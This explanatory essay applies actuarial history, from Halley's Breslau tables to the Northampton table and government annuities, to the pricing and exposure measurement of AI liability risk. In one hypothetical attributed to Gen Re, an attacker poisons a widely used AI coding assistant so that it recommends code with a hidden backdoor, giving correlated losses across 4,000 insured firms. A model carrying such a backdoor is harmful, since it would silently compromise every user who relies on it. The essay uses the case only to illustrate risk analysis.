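# What the history of actuarial reserving teaches about pricing tail risk from AI

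## How insurers put a price on losses that have not happened yet

An insurer collects a small, fixed sum from each of many people or firms and uses the money to compensate the few who suffer a loss. It has to set its price before anyone knows who those few will be or how much they will lose. Actuaries make the estimates behind that price. They also do the reserving, which means working out how much money the insurer must hold while claims are still coming in and lawsuits are unresolved. They can draw on long records for house fires, car crashes and deaths at a given age.

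Businesses now want similar protection against losses from artificial intelligence (AI), such as wrong advice from a chatbot, discrimination by a hiring tool, or faulty AI-written code. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, more than 90% of business respondents in the six largest insurance markets said they would value such cover. Records of most of these losses go back only a few years, and none exist for the largest conceivable losses.

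### A pool of 1,000 firms

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each firm has a 1% chance in any year of a loss that costs $1 million. Actuaries call the amount of activity that could produce a loss the *exposure*. Here it is 1,000 firms, each covered for one year. The *frequency* is the number of losses per unit of exposure, or 0.01, and the *severity* is the cost of one loss. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

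1,000 firm-years × 0.01 losses per firm-year × $1 million per loss = $10 million

The insurer should therefore plan for about ten losses a year, which works out at $10,000 per firm.

Choosing the unit of exposure can be hard. *Ratemaking* (2001), a Casualty Actuarial Society textbook, gives the example of product liability, where the most appropriate unit might be the number of products in use, but insurers generally cannot find out that number. AI poses a similar problem. If insurers count firms, one that runs ten chatbot conversations a day counts the same as one that runs ten thousand.

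The *premium*, the price of cover, has to exceed the expected loss of $10,000 per firm. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides the premium into the expected loss, a loading for expenses and a safety loading for uncertainty. If expenses come to $3,000 per firm and the insurer adds $1,500 for uncertainty, each firm pays $14,500 and the pool of 1,000 firms collects $14.5 million.

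*Reserves* cover losses that have occurred but that the insurer has not yet paid. Say ten firms suffer losses during the year. By the end of December, eight have reported their losses to the insurer, and it has paid four of them. It still owes $6 million, so it must set aside $4 million for the claims it knows about and $2 million for losses incurred but not reported (IBNR). In practice, the insurer doesn't know how many losses are unreported, so it has to estimate them.

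*Capital* is the money an insurer holds beyond its reserves in case losses exceed the estimate. The international association of insurance supervisors, IAIS (2026), defines capital resources as financial resources that can absorb losses, broadly assets minus liabilities. The pool needs capital even if the 1% estimate is exactly right. If losses are independent, there will be between 7 and 13 of them in about three years out of four, but 16 or more in about one year in twenty. With 16 losses, the insurer pays $16 million in claims and $3 million in expenses but collects only $14.5 million in premiums, so the remaining $4.5 million must come from capital.

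This kind of fluctuation shrinks relative to expected losses as an insurer covers more firms. Among 1,000 firms, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing from year to year, is about 3 losses against an expected 10, or 31%. Among 100,000 firms, it is about 31 against an expected 1,000, or 3%. In *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984), the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner describes an apparent paradox, that an insurer must build its own stability out of the uncertainties it takes over from other people. Berliner's answer is that a larger book of sensibly chosen risks fluctuates less relative to its premium income.

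Selling more policies does not, however, help an insurer that has misjudged how often losses occur. If the true chance of a loss is 2% a year, an insurer covering 1,000 firms should expect 20 losses a year, and the premium falls short by $8,500 per firm. Selling the same policy to 100,000 firms raises the yearly shortfall from $8.5 million to $850 million. Actuaries call the risk of a wrong estimate parameter risk, and the risk of ordinary bad luck process risk. Parameter risk is the larger worry where there is little past loss data.

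### Two meanings of "tail"

Actuaries use the word "tail" for two different things. *Tail risk* is the risk of rare losses far larger than the usual ones, which sit at the thin end of a graph of losses by amount. *Long-tail liability* is liability whose claims arrive or settle many years after the insurer sold the cover. A hurricane can cause enormous losses, yet insurers know most of the bill fairly soon. The claim for a factory worker's hearing loss is small by comparison but may come decades after the noise.

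A loss can also be both large and slow to emerge. The economist Zeckhauser (1995) argued in *Insurance and Catastrophes* that many catastrophes develop over years and result from human activity, rather than striking without warning. His example was the expansion of liability in the United States.

AI may well combine losses across many firms with long delays before claims arrive. A defect in a widely used model could cause losses at many firms. A biased hiring tool could turn away qualified applicants for years before anyone compares the outcomes and sues, and some of the claims would then fall on policies the insurer had long stopped thinking about. The Geneva Association makes the related point that losses from generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code) can grow large, particularly when a failure persists for a long time. The long delays are still an inference from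 how such harms work, since generative AI has not been in wide use long enough to show them.

### When a risk counts as insurable

Some risks are unsuitable for pooling. In *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982), Berliner listed nine criteria that insurers still apply to new hazards. Most are self-explanatory, but information asymmetry covers two problems. *Moral hazard* arises when a firm takes less care because it has insurance. *Adverse selection* arises when the firms most likely to suffer losses are the most eager to buy cover, and the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. The table lists the criteria, as Biener and colleagues state them, beside the difficulties that the Geneva Association sees in generative AI.

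| Criterion | Requirement | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Independent and predictable | Without systematic validation, hard to tell whether failures occur at random |
| Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Wrong or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | Potentially high, and very different from one use to another |
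| Loss frequency | Enough losses each year | Little data yet, though enough losses likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive | Insurers struggle to verify how firms manage their systems |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs and stays affordable | Extra loading for uncertainty may strain smaller firms |
| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
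| Public policy | Consistent with social values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective. The most serious failures it identifies are all among the actuarial criteria (the first five rows). It considers older AI systems, built for narrow tasks such as classification, relatively insurable.

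The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses these ratings in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It counts three outright failures, including maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. The difference matters because more claims may fix a shortage of losses but may not steady an unstable average. To show how unstable the average is, CSIS lists cases in which AI generated false content: 812 Canadian dollars for an Air Canada chatbot's error, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup after a deepfake fraud, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI company Anthropic. The copyright case fits that heading poorly, and an insurer would normally price a customer dispute, a theft and a mass copyright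 claim under separate policies, each with a narrower spread of losses.

CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure and offers more direct evidence for it. It cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, whose organisers admitted that most answers were based on opinion rather than data. Insurers often could not tell whether a client used AI in its ordinary business.

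Insurers may still sell cover for a risk that scores poorly on Berliner's list. Biener and colleagues tested cyber risk against the same criteria, using 994 losses from a database of 22,075 operational losses. They judged the maximum and average losses tolerable, but found serious problems with interrelated losses, scarce data and information asymmetry. Insurers still sold cyber policies, but protected themselves with high deductibles (the part of each loss that the buyer bears) and low maximum payouts, which left many buyers with policies of little value. Insurers could end up selling similarly limited cover for AI risks.

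### Known odds and unknown odds

Several of Berliner's criteria rest on an older distinction between risk and uncertainty, which people run together in everyday speech. The American economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used *risk* for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used *uncertainty* for situations where they don't know this, usually because the case is too unusual to belong to any such group. A throw of a die is a risk known by calculation, and fire insurance comes close to a risk known from statistics. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty and can only estimate the outcome.

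In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, applied this to AI using two urns of 20 marbles, an example it took from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and a fair stake can be calculated. The bet on the second urn looks identical, but nobody can attach a probability to it because the urn is made of frosted glass that hides the mix of marbles.

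Gen Re then constructed a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each year about 2% of its policyholders suffer a contained incident costing $250,000 on average, for a total of 200 claims and $50 million. The insurer knows the frequency and average cost from its own experience. In a second scenario, 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons the underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. No insurer has recorded such an event. Each policy has a $2 million limit, so the insurer can calculate a maximum loss of $8 billion, but it can't calculate an expected loss because it doesn't know how often such an event would happen.

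Knight drew a less sharp line between risk and uncertainty than this use of his work suggests. He saw only gradations between a uniform group of insured lives and a wholly unique judgment, and he thought the pure extremes probably never occur. He also noted that underwriters at Lloyd's would insure businesses against the postponement of a coronation, on what he called almost pure guesswork. Careful underwriters could profit from such policies because gains on one venture offset losses on another, even when the ventures had nothing in common.

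That counts against the view that risks cannot be insured without data. It is less reassuring for the coding assistant, because 4,000 firms with the same backdoor would go wrong for the same reason, unlike a coronation in London and a wet summer elsewhere. Knight saw moral hazard as a further obstacle. Ordinary business decisions are hard to insure partly because the factors that matter most are internal to the person making them, and an outsider can neither classify nor control those factors. An insurer faces a similar problem in judging how carefully a client supervises its AI.

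### Who bears the loss

An insurer prices only what it would have to pay, so the price also depends on who bears a loss. The *developer* is the company that builds an AI model, and the *deployer* is the company that uses it. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other large developers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers promise to cover their customers against infringement claims.

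If a deployer pays $60,000 a year in fees and its chatbot causes $1 million of harm, the deployer can recover at most $60,000 from the developer under such a contract. The deployer bears the other $940,000 unless its own insurer pays.

It is often unclear whether an insurer will pay for an AI loss. Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, so insurers may owe money for losses they never priced, a situation known as *silent cover*. More than 60% of medium-sized and larger firms in the Geneva Association survey believed that they already had cover for generative AI. Some may be wrong, or may soon be, as insurers add AI exclusions to standard policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers expressly cover some types of AI loss, exclude others and leave many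 in between. It relies on what insurers say publicly, which may differ from what they would pay on a claim.

AI developers bear some large losses themselves. CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI has insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and says that Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI policies for other firms cover at most $25 million to $50 million. When a small deployer has neither insurance nor savings, the person harmed bears the loss. That person has no contract with the developer but may try to sue it directly, and their chances of success depend on liability law.

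Insurers estimating AI losses need to know which actuarial methods still work when data are scarce, the technology changes within months and one model serves thousands of firms. The example of the pool of 1,000 firms left out all three difficulties. It assumed a known loss frequency of 1%, whereas an insurer of AI must infer the frequency from a handful of losses or from none. It also assumed that the frequency stayed the same from year to year, but an AI developer may replace a model before the claims from the old one have arrived. Finally, it assumed that the firms' losses were independent, which made ten losses likely and several hundred practically impossible. If all 1,000 firms rely on the same model, the insurer has to take seriously the possibility of several hundred losses in one year.

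## How life tables were built from a few thousand deaths

In the eighteenth century, life insurers learned to work out death rates from records. They used a *life table*, which gives the chance of dying at each age and the number of people who survive to the next. It served for both life insurance, which pays out when someone dies, and life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until then.

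### From death records to a price

Suppose an insurer has records of people aged 60 to 62. For each age, it divides the number of deaths by the exposure, here the number of lives it observed for a year, to get a death rate. It then applies the rates in turn to an imaginary group of 1,000 people who have just turned 60. In the first year 3% die, leaving 970. In the second year 4% of those die, leaving about 931. In the third year 5% of those die, so about 885 reach the age of 63.

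| Age | Lives observed for a year | Deaths observed | Death rate | Alive at start of year, out of 1,000 | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 1,000 | 30.0 |
| 61 | 1,500 | 60 | 4% | 970 | 38.8 |
| 62 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 931.2 | 46.6 |

Take an annuity that pays a 60-year-old £100 at the end of each of the next three years, if the person is still alive. The insurer multiplies each payment by the chance that the buyer survives to receive it. It then discounts the result, because money it holds today earns interest. At 4% interest the price before expenses is:

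£100 × (0.970 ÷ 1.04 + 0.931 ÷ 1.04² + 0.885 ÷ 1.04³) = £258

Three certain payments of £100 would cost £278. The annuity costs less because some buyers die before collecting everything.

A three-year life insurance policy uses the deaths instead of the survivors. If it pays £1,000 at the end of the year in which the person dies, the price is:

£1,000 × (0.0300 ÷ 1.04 + 0.0388 ÷ 1.04² + 0.0466 ÷ 1.04³) = £106

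Most buyers would rather pay yearly, but a premium that followed the risk would rise from £29 in the first year to £48 in the third. A *level premium* stays the same every year. To calculate it, the insurer divides £106 by 2.79, the present value of £1 a year from buyers still alive to pay it, and gets £38. In the first year that is £9 more than the risk costs. The insurer has to keep the excess for the later years, when the risk costs more than the premium. Over a whole lifetime, the excess grows into a large reserve.

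### Breslau, the Scottish clergy and the Equitable

The Encyclopaedia Britannica's 1860 entry on *Annualrent* dates the science of annuities from a paper that the astronomer Edmond Halley published in 1693. Halley used records from Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland, which listed 6,193 births and 5,869 burials from 1687 through 1691. The records gave the ages of the dead but did not count the living, so Halley could not divide the deaths by the number of people at risk.

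Halley treated the population as stationary, meaning that births equal deaths every year and nobody moves in or out. In such a town, the number of people who turn 60 in a year equals the number who die that year at 60 or older, so burials alone are enough to build the table. Breslau did not quite fit this assumption, since it had about 65 more births than burials a year. Halley suggested that army recruitment might account for the difference.

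*Mortality Tables* (Moir, 1909) estimates that nearly seventy years passed before insurers adopted Halley's principles, partly because the calculations were laborious. In 1724 the mathematician Abraham de Moivre tried to simplify them by assuming that an equal number of people die every year until none are left at 86. His shortcut agreed well with Halley's table between the ages of 30 and 70, but according to Encyclopaedia Britannica it probably held the subject back by drawing attention away from real death records.

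In 1744 the Church of Scotland set up a fund for the widows and children of its ministers and of university professors. *Early actuarial work in eighteenth-century Scotland* (2014) names the ministers Robert Wallace and Alexander Webster and the mathematician Colin Maclaurin as chiefly responsible. They estimated that, of about 930 ministers in post, 27 would die in an average year and 18 of them would leave widows. Numbers this small vary a lot from year to year, and 22 or 32 deaths would not have been unusual. But the number of parishes hardly changed, so the clergy were closer to a stationary population than most towns were.

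The fund also kept collecting data. In 1744 the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland ordered presbyteries, the local church courts, to keep separate records for the scheme (*Acts*, 1744). In 1748 the trustees published their workings as *Calculations, with the principles and data On which they are instituted*.

The mathematician James Dodson, whom an older life insurer, the Amicable, had turned down as a member, worked out level premiums that depended on a person's age on joining. He took his death rates from London's burial returns, which covered roughly half a million deaths but described an unusually deadly city. His work became the basis of the Equitable, founded in 1762, which ran into severe trouble in 2000 over a different promise. According to *Did anyone learn anything from the Equitable Life?* (Roberts, 2012), the society accepted only healthy applicants in safe occupations.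 They outlived Dodson's projections, and the business made more money than anyone had expected.

### The Northampton table

In 1780 Richard Price, a minister and writer on annuities, recommended that the Equitable replace its table with one from either Chester or Northampton. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, a nineteenth-century handbook, reports that premiums on the Northampton table were so far below the old ones that the society added 15% to soften the fall in its income. The Northampton premiums turned out to be too high even before the 15% was added.

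Price had the ages at death of 4,689 people buried in the parish of All Saints between 1735 and 1780. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* reprints the figures: 2,654 died before 30 and 2,035 afterwards. On the stationary assumption, 43% of those born in the parish would have lived to 30.

Price's table showed higher mortality, with only 38% reaching 30. The reason seems to be that there were only 4,220 christenings, 469 fewer than the burials, according to the handbook's *Explanation of the Construction and Use of the Tables in Part II*. If the extra 469 burials were of people who had moved to the parish as adults and died after 30, then 1,566 of the 4,220 children born there reached 30, or 37%, which is close to Price's figure. But parents who did not christen their babies, such as Baptists, would have left the same gap without any newcomers. The registers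 also showed more deaths between 20 and 30 than between 30 and 40, which Price attributed to accidental local causes and smoothed out.

In the 1840s William Farr, a statistician at the General Register Office, checked Price's Northampton table. The office was by then recording births and deaths nationally. The Spectator's *Life-Insurance Premiums and Policies* (1849) reports that Farr found an average lifetime in Northampton of 37.57 years, while a table made by Price's method gave 24.88. Farr concluded that the population had never been stationary and that the table had been wrong from the start.

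Others thought that people had begun to live longer since Price's day. Farr's figures come from later records, so they cannot entirely rule this out. Either way, the small number of deaths was not the main problem. With 4,689 burials, chance alone would typically shift the average age at death by about five months, but the table was off by more than twelve years.

In 1815 the actuary Joshua Milne built a better table from 1,840 deaths in two Carlisle parishes over nine years, less than half as many deaths as Price had. But Milne had counts of the living at each age, so he could divide deaths by exposure directly. Encyclopaedia Britannica notes that his death rates came very near those of the Equitable's members between the ages of 10 and 50, an independent check that the Northampton table failed.

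### What the government lost on annuities

In 1808 the British government began to exchange life annuities for its perpetual bonds, so that its payments would end when people died. It based the terms on the Northampton table, apparently on the advice of William Morgan, the Equitable's actuary. Buyers could name anyone as the *nominee*, the person whose death would end the payments, and the price took no account of sex. Rothschild (2007), in *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets*, counted 6,892 annuities sold up to the start of 1826, of which 70% depended on the lives of women, who lived longer than men. Insurance offices bought annuities and resold them at a profit. The commissioners of Greenwich Hospital, a home for retired sailors, bought annuities on the lives of their healthiest pensioners.

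The government had early warning. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, describes a petition from Moses Wing, who had written to the Chancellor of the Exchequer in May 1819 to point out losses of 8% to 24% on some annuities. The Chancellor answered that a change was not expedient and that new tables would be difficult to compute. The government appointed John Finlaison that year to study its annuitants, but he did not report until 1829, after Parliament had stopped the annuity sales.

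Contemporaries disagreed about the size of the loss. The Spectator's *Insurance Societies* (1828) quotes a letter in which Finlaison put it at £8,000 a week, or more than £400,000 a year. William Huskisson, who had been at the Treasury when the scheme began, found this incredible because the government was paying only £640,000 a year on all the annuities together. Hansard reports that another member replied that Huskisson had confused capital with interest. The next day Lord Althorp defended Finlaison's method but put the loss much lower, at £95,000 a year, or about £8,000 a month.

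Wing's estimate was £2.7 million on £12 million of bonds, though only at some of the rates on offer. Althorp's explanation, also in Hansard, allows a rough check of that figure. Finlaison had calculated that by the time the last annuitant died, some sixty years later, the government would have paid off £32 million less debt than if it had left the bonds to accumulate in its debt-reduction fund at 4.5% interest. Discounted back sixty years at the same rate, that comes to about £2.3 million.

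A loss of between £2 million and £3 million therefore looks plausible. A loss of £2.3 million over nineteen years of sales averages about £120,000 a year, which is closer to Althorp's rate than to the weekly figure in the letter. The weekly figure might still be accurate for the last and worst years, since Finlaison wrote that the loss was growing.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the table and how much from buyers who chose long-lived nominees. Rothschild found that the early nominees were on course to outlive the table's predictions by at least 0.6 years for men and 1.5 years for women, and took this as a sign of adverse selection. That interpretation assumes the Northampton table accurately represented the general population, which Farr denied.

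The evidence for selection is cleaner after 1829, when the government resumed sales with separate prices for men and women based on Finlaison's study of earlier annuitants. Few of those annuitants had been over 75 when they were nominated, so the rates for old men came mostly from people who had joined young and aged. Speculators searched the countryside for vigorous old men. Rothschild calculates that the 288 men they nominated at ages 73 to 84 lived 25% longer after nomination than Finlaison's table predicted, and that the 34 they nominated at 85 or over lived 94% longer.

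### Prudent for one promise, reckless for another

The Equitable and the Treasury used the same life table, but the Equitable grew rich and the Treasury lost heavily. A member named Monck told the Commons in 1828 that this was because the Equitable paid out when people died, while the Treasury paid them for as long as they lived.

Suppose the true death rates in the three-age example are half those in the table. The insurer has then charged £106 for a life insurance policy that costs it £54, and £258 for an annuity that costs it £268. Overstating deaths is therefore cautious when pricing life insurance but rash when pricing annuities. Farr's figures for Northampton show the same thing on a larger scale. A 20-year-old insuring £1,000 should have paid about £15 10s a year, but offices using the common version of the table charged £21 16s, or 41% more. An annuity of £1 a year from birth, at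 3% interest, cost £12.27 by Price's table, although a lifetime of 37 years made it worth about £17.

The worst case therefore depends on what the policy covers, so an actuary can't make an estimate safe simply by assuming the worst. An insurer that sells both kinds of policy may need a different margin for each.

### Why deaths suited the method

The life table had faults, but it worked well enough to support an industry, largely because death is a clear event. Each person dies once, and parish clerks had reasons to record deaths whether or not anyone was insured. Disputes over policies were usually about what applicants had said about their health, and seldom about whether they had died.

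The people at risk can also be counted, although this proved easier to get wrong. In 1821 Morgan published a table of deaths at the Equitable over twenty years "among a population exceeding 150,000 persons". The scientist Thomas Young took this as the number insured at any one time and concluded that only one in 1,500 died each year. Morgan had added together twenty yearly totals, so the average was about 7,500 and the death rate one in 75. Even a rate of one in 75 was too low, because Morgan later found that the totals counted policies, and some members held several. Most counts of AI incidents include no figure for exposure at all.

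Death rates also changed slowly. John Herries, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons in 1828 that yearly deaths in Britain had fallen from one in 40 people to one in 56 over forty years. The rate fell by less than 1% a year, so a ten-year-old table was still usable, though slightly unfavourable to anyone selling annuities.

Finally, most deaths were independent of one another, except in epidemics. In 1828 the politician Joseph Hume warned that thirty years without a great epidemic were no reason to expect none in future. According to the Registrar-General, cholera killed 53,293 people in England and Wales in 1849, and total deaths reached 440,839, about 41,000 more than the year before. If deaths were independent, chance would typically move the yearly total by only about 650. Still, the 1849 cholera raised total deaths by only about 10%, which a life office that overcharged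 its younger members by 41% could easily absorb.

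## Counting AI incidents and the use that produces them

To build a life table, actuaries needed a clear event, a count of the people at risk, death rates that changed slowly, and deaths that were mostly independent. AI losses meet none of these conditions well. There is no agreed list of losses and hardly any data on exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is about eightfold growth in a year. It also reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so failures at different firms may share a cause.

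Better records could help with the first two problems, the unclear definition of an event and the missing exposure data, but they can't slow the technology down or make the losses independent.

### What the databases count

Most published figures on AI incidents are based on the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before adding it to an existing incident or opening a new one. Atherton (2026), who helps edit the archive, reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

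The database's editors added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026, 109 in the next three and 148 in the three after that. Atherton warns against treating such batches as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because reports of faked election videos there prompted Atherton to work back through the local press. The latest batch also includes older incidents, such as an earthquake alert that failed in February 2023 and a scam that the database dates to 2020.

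Counting by the date of the incident gives a steadier series. Globaia, a website with its own timeline of AI failures, cites Stanford University's AI Index as counting 362 incidents in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The previous edition of the Index counted 233 for 2024, so the total grew by about 55% in a year. Each total reflects the records available when it was compiled. Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the archive keeps updating its figures for past years, so the 2025 total will probably rise as editors find older cases.

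The AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses a language model to sort the archive's incidents by cause and type of harm, without adding any of its own. It classifies about half as intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. In an older version of the tracker, 329 of the 426 incidents in the malicious-use category were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Fraudsters do not buy liability insurance, so a large part of the count has little to do with the policies that a hospital or a software firm would want.

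The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that works almost without human editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events that mention AI, about 1,000 a day.
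2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where AI led to actual harm, as hazards, where it plausibly could have, or as unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately, and the majority decides the event's final label.
4. Another model compares the event with similar ones already in the monitor and merges any duplicates.

The OECD says in one place that its monitor finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds an average of 30. That would be about 3,700 or 11,000 a year, ten to thirty times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Part of the gap comes from including hazards, and part may come from double counting, since the monitor collects articles about an event for only four days and is likely to treat later coverage as a new event.

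Neither source, then, has a unit as clearly defined as a burial. The incidents also vary widely in size. In July 2026 Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. The AI Incident Database counts that as one incident, just as it does a graduation ceremony in Arizona at which a name-reading system skipped some students. An insurer might receive thousands of claims from the first and none from the second.

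### Losses that stay out of the news

Public sources are probably weakest on the kind of business losses an insurer most needs to count. A firm whose AI agent corrupts its accounts, for example, has no reason to tell a journalist. It may not even know, since Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. If the firm harms a customer, the two sides may settle privately.

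Near misses seldom appear either, although Our World in Data (2026) describes the AI Incident Database series as covering systems that "caused or nearly caused harm". The database includes a few, such as a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. Unlike a near miss on a public road, one inside a bank's payment system usually has no witnesses.

Dollar amounts are also scarce. Some incident titles in Atherton's list include one, ranging from about $2,000 lost to a cloned voice in Indore, India, to nearly $1 million taken from a pensioner in Ontario. These are mostly scams, where the victim knows exactly how much was taken. The cost of a wrongful arrest or a leaked file depends on a court ruling or a settlement, which may come after the press has lost interest. An actuary can estimate frequency roughly from such records but can learn almost nothing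 about severity.

### An index of incidents per unit of use

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming safer, because people use far more of it each year. The usual measure of road safety is deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent measure for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, from public data for 2023 to 2025. The analysis comes from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance services for AI and would benefit if insurers saw the risk as manageable.

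The company built one index of incidents and one of usage. It divided each data series by its own value in 2023, so that they all started at 1, and averaged them. The incident index has four parts:

- reports in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- lawsuits over such systems, of which 173 were left after the company had removed duplicates and unrelated cases
- OpenAI's disclosures of complaints, content removals and reports of child sexual abuse material
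- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and reports of the same material

The usage index combines five measures: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to offset the weight of consumer use in the other four.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. In round numbers, incidents grew by 100% a year, or doubled, while usage grew by 350% a year, or 4.5 times. Each year the ratio of incidents to usage was therefore multiplied by 2 ÷ 4.5, or 0.44. Over two years that gives:

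(2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.2

Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The exact index values give a fall of 80.4% (1 − 3.77 ÷ 19.26).

To test the result, the company recalculated it leaving out each series in turn, and then every possible pair. With one series missing, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, where the only incident data left were the two AI companies' own disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data for 2023. That is plausible, since Anthropic's series has no usable starting point, but it means that the finding depends heavily on press reports and court filings.

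Leaving series out also cannot reveal a bias that most of them share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. This would explain the whole decline only if the recorded share of incidents had fallen by a factor of five, say from 10% to 2%. A drop that large in two years seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain much of the decline.

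They list other weaknesses in the index. Three yearly figures are too few for a statistical test. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' willingness to sue as well as on harm. The companies' disclosures include harm they prevented, and the numbers rise when a company gets better at detecting abuse, which probably makes the decline look smaller than it was. The usage data mainly reflect consumers, although the report is about insuring businesses. The index also doesn't account for the size of losses.

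An insurer also can't set a premium from an index that starts at 1 alone, because the index shows how a rate has changed but not what the rate is. Total losses can also rise while the technology improves. The pool of 1,000 firms expected ten losses a year. If each firm's use of AI and its losses had both grown in line with the index, the pool would have had about 38 losses two years later. An insurer still charging the original $14,500 per firm would have collected $14.5 million and paid about $38 million in claims.

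### Why another count grew half as fast

The insurance broker WTW estimates much lower growth in incidents, roughly 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). Some months earlier, Booth (2026) gave the same rate for the same years in TIME and attributed it to the AI Incident Database, which is probably WTW's source too.

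The two estimates are close on the data they share. Growth of 50% a year is a 2.25-fold increase over two years. In Trout and colleagues' analysis, the AI Incident Database series slightly more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, even though their series covers a later period and leaves out older kinds of AI. Their composite grows faster because it averages this series with others, above all OpenAI's disclosures. Without those disclosures, the incident index reaches only 2.54 by 2025, or about 59% growth a year. Without the AI Incident Database, it reaches 5.94, or about 144% a year.

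The headline growth rate of 100% depends a good deal on whether a removed post or a banned account counts as an incident. An insurer normally wouldn't count either, because nobody can claim for them. Excluding them would lower the growth rate and make the trend look better still. If incidents grew by 50% a year and usage by 350%, the ratio of incidents to usage would fall by 89% in two years instead of 80%.

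### Choosing a unit of exposure

The other half of the ratio depends just as much on which series is chosen. Trout and colleagues also compared individual series with one another, as shown below. The last column converts each result to a yearly rate because one comparison covers only one year.

| Incidents | Use | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Yearly fall in incidents per unit of use |
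|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | About 2.2 times | 25 times | 71% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | About 3 times | 25 times | 65% |
| Whole incident index | Whole usage index | 2023–2025 | 3.77 times | 19.26 times | 56% |
| OpenAI's disclosures | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 12.5% |

The last row matches incidents to use most closely, because both come from the same company. It shows the smallest improvement, which may be because OpenAI got better at finding violations.

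The rows differ in both what they count as an incident and the unit of use. To separate the two, suppose a firm has 10 AI losses in one year and 20 in the next, as its staff move from a chatbot to agents that work alone.

| Unit of exposure | First year | Second year | Change in losses per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's revenue | $50 million | $55 million | +82% |
| Users | 1,000 | 1,200 | +67% |
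| Tasks | 200,000 | 600,000 | −33% |
| Hours of autonomous action | 500 | 2,000 | −50% |
| Tokens | 1 billion | 10 billion | −80% |

The losses are the same in every row, but the firm's AI could appear much more dangerous or much safer than it was a year earlier.

Revenue is the easiest unit of exposure to obtain, since insurers already ask for it, but it barely changes when a firm starts using AI heavily. Counting users or firms ignores how heavily each one uses AI. Model providers measure tokens precisely for billing, but newer models that reason at length before answering can use many times more tokens for a small gain in quality. An insurer counting tokens would then see exposure rise sharply and the loss rate fall, with no real change in risk.

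Tasks come closer to miles driven, since each task is a new opportunity for something to go wrong. But a task might be a two-line email or a day's work on a payment system. Hours of autonomous action account for the length of the work, although a faster agent does more, and can do more damage, in each hour. None of the five series in the usage index directly measures tasks or hours of autonomous action.

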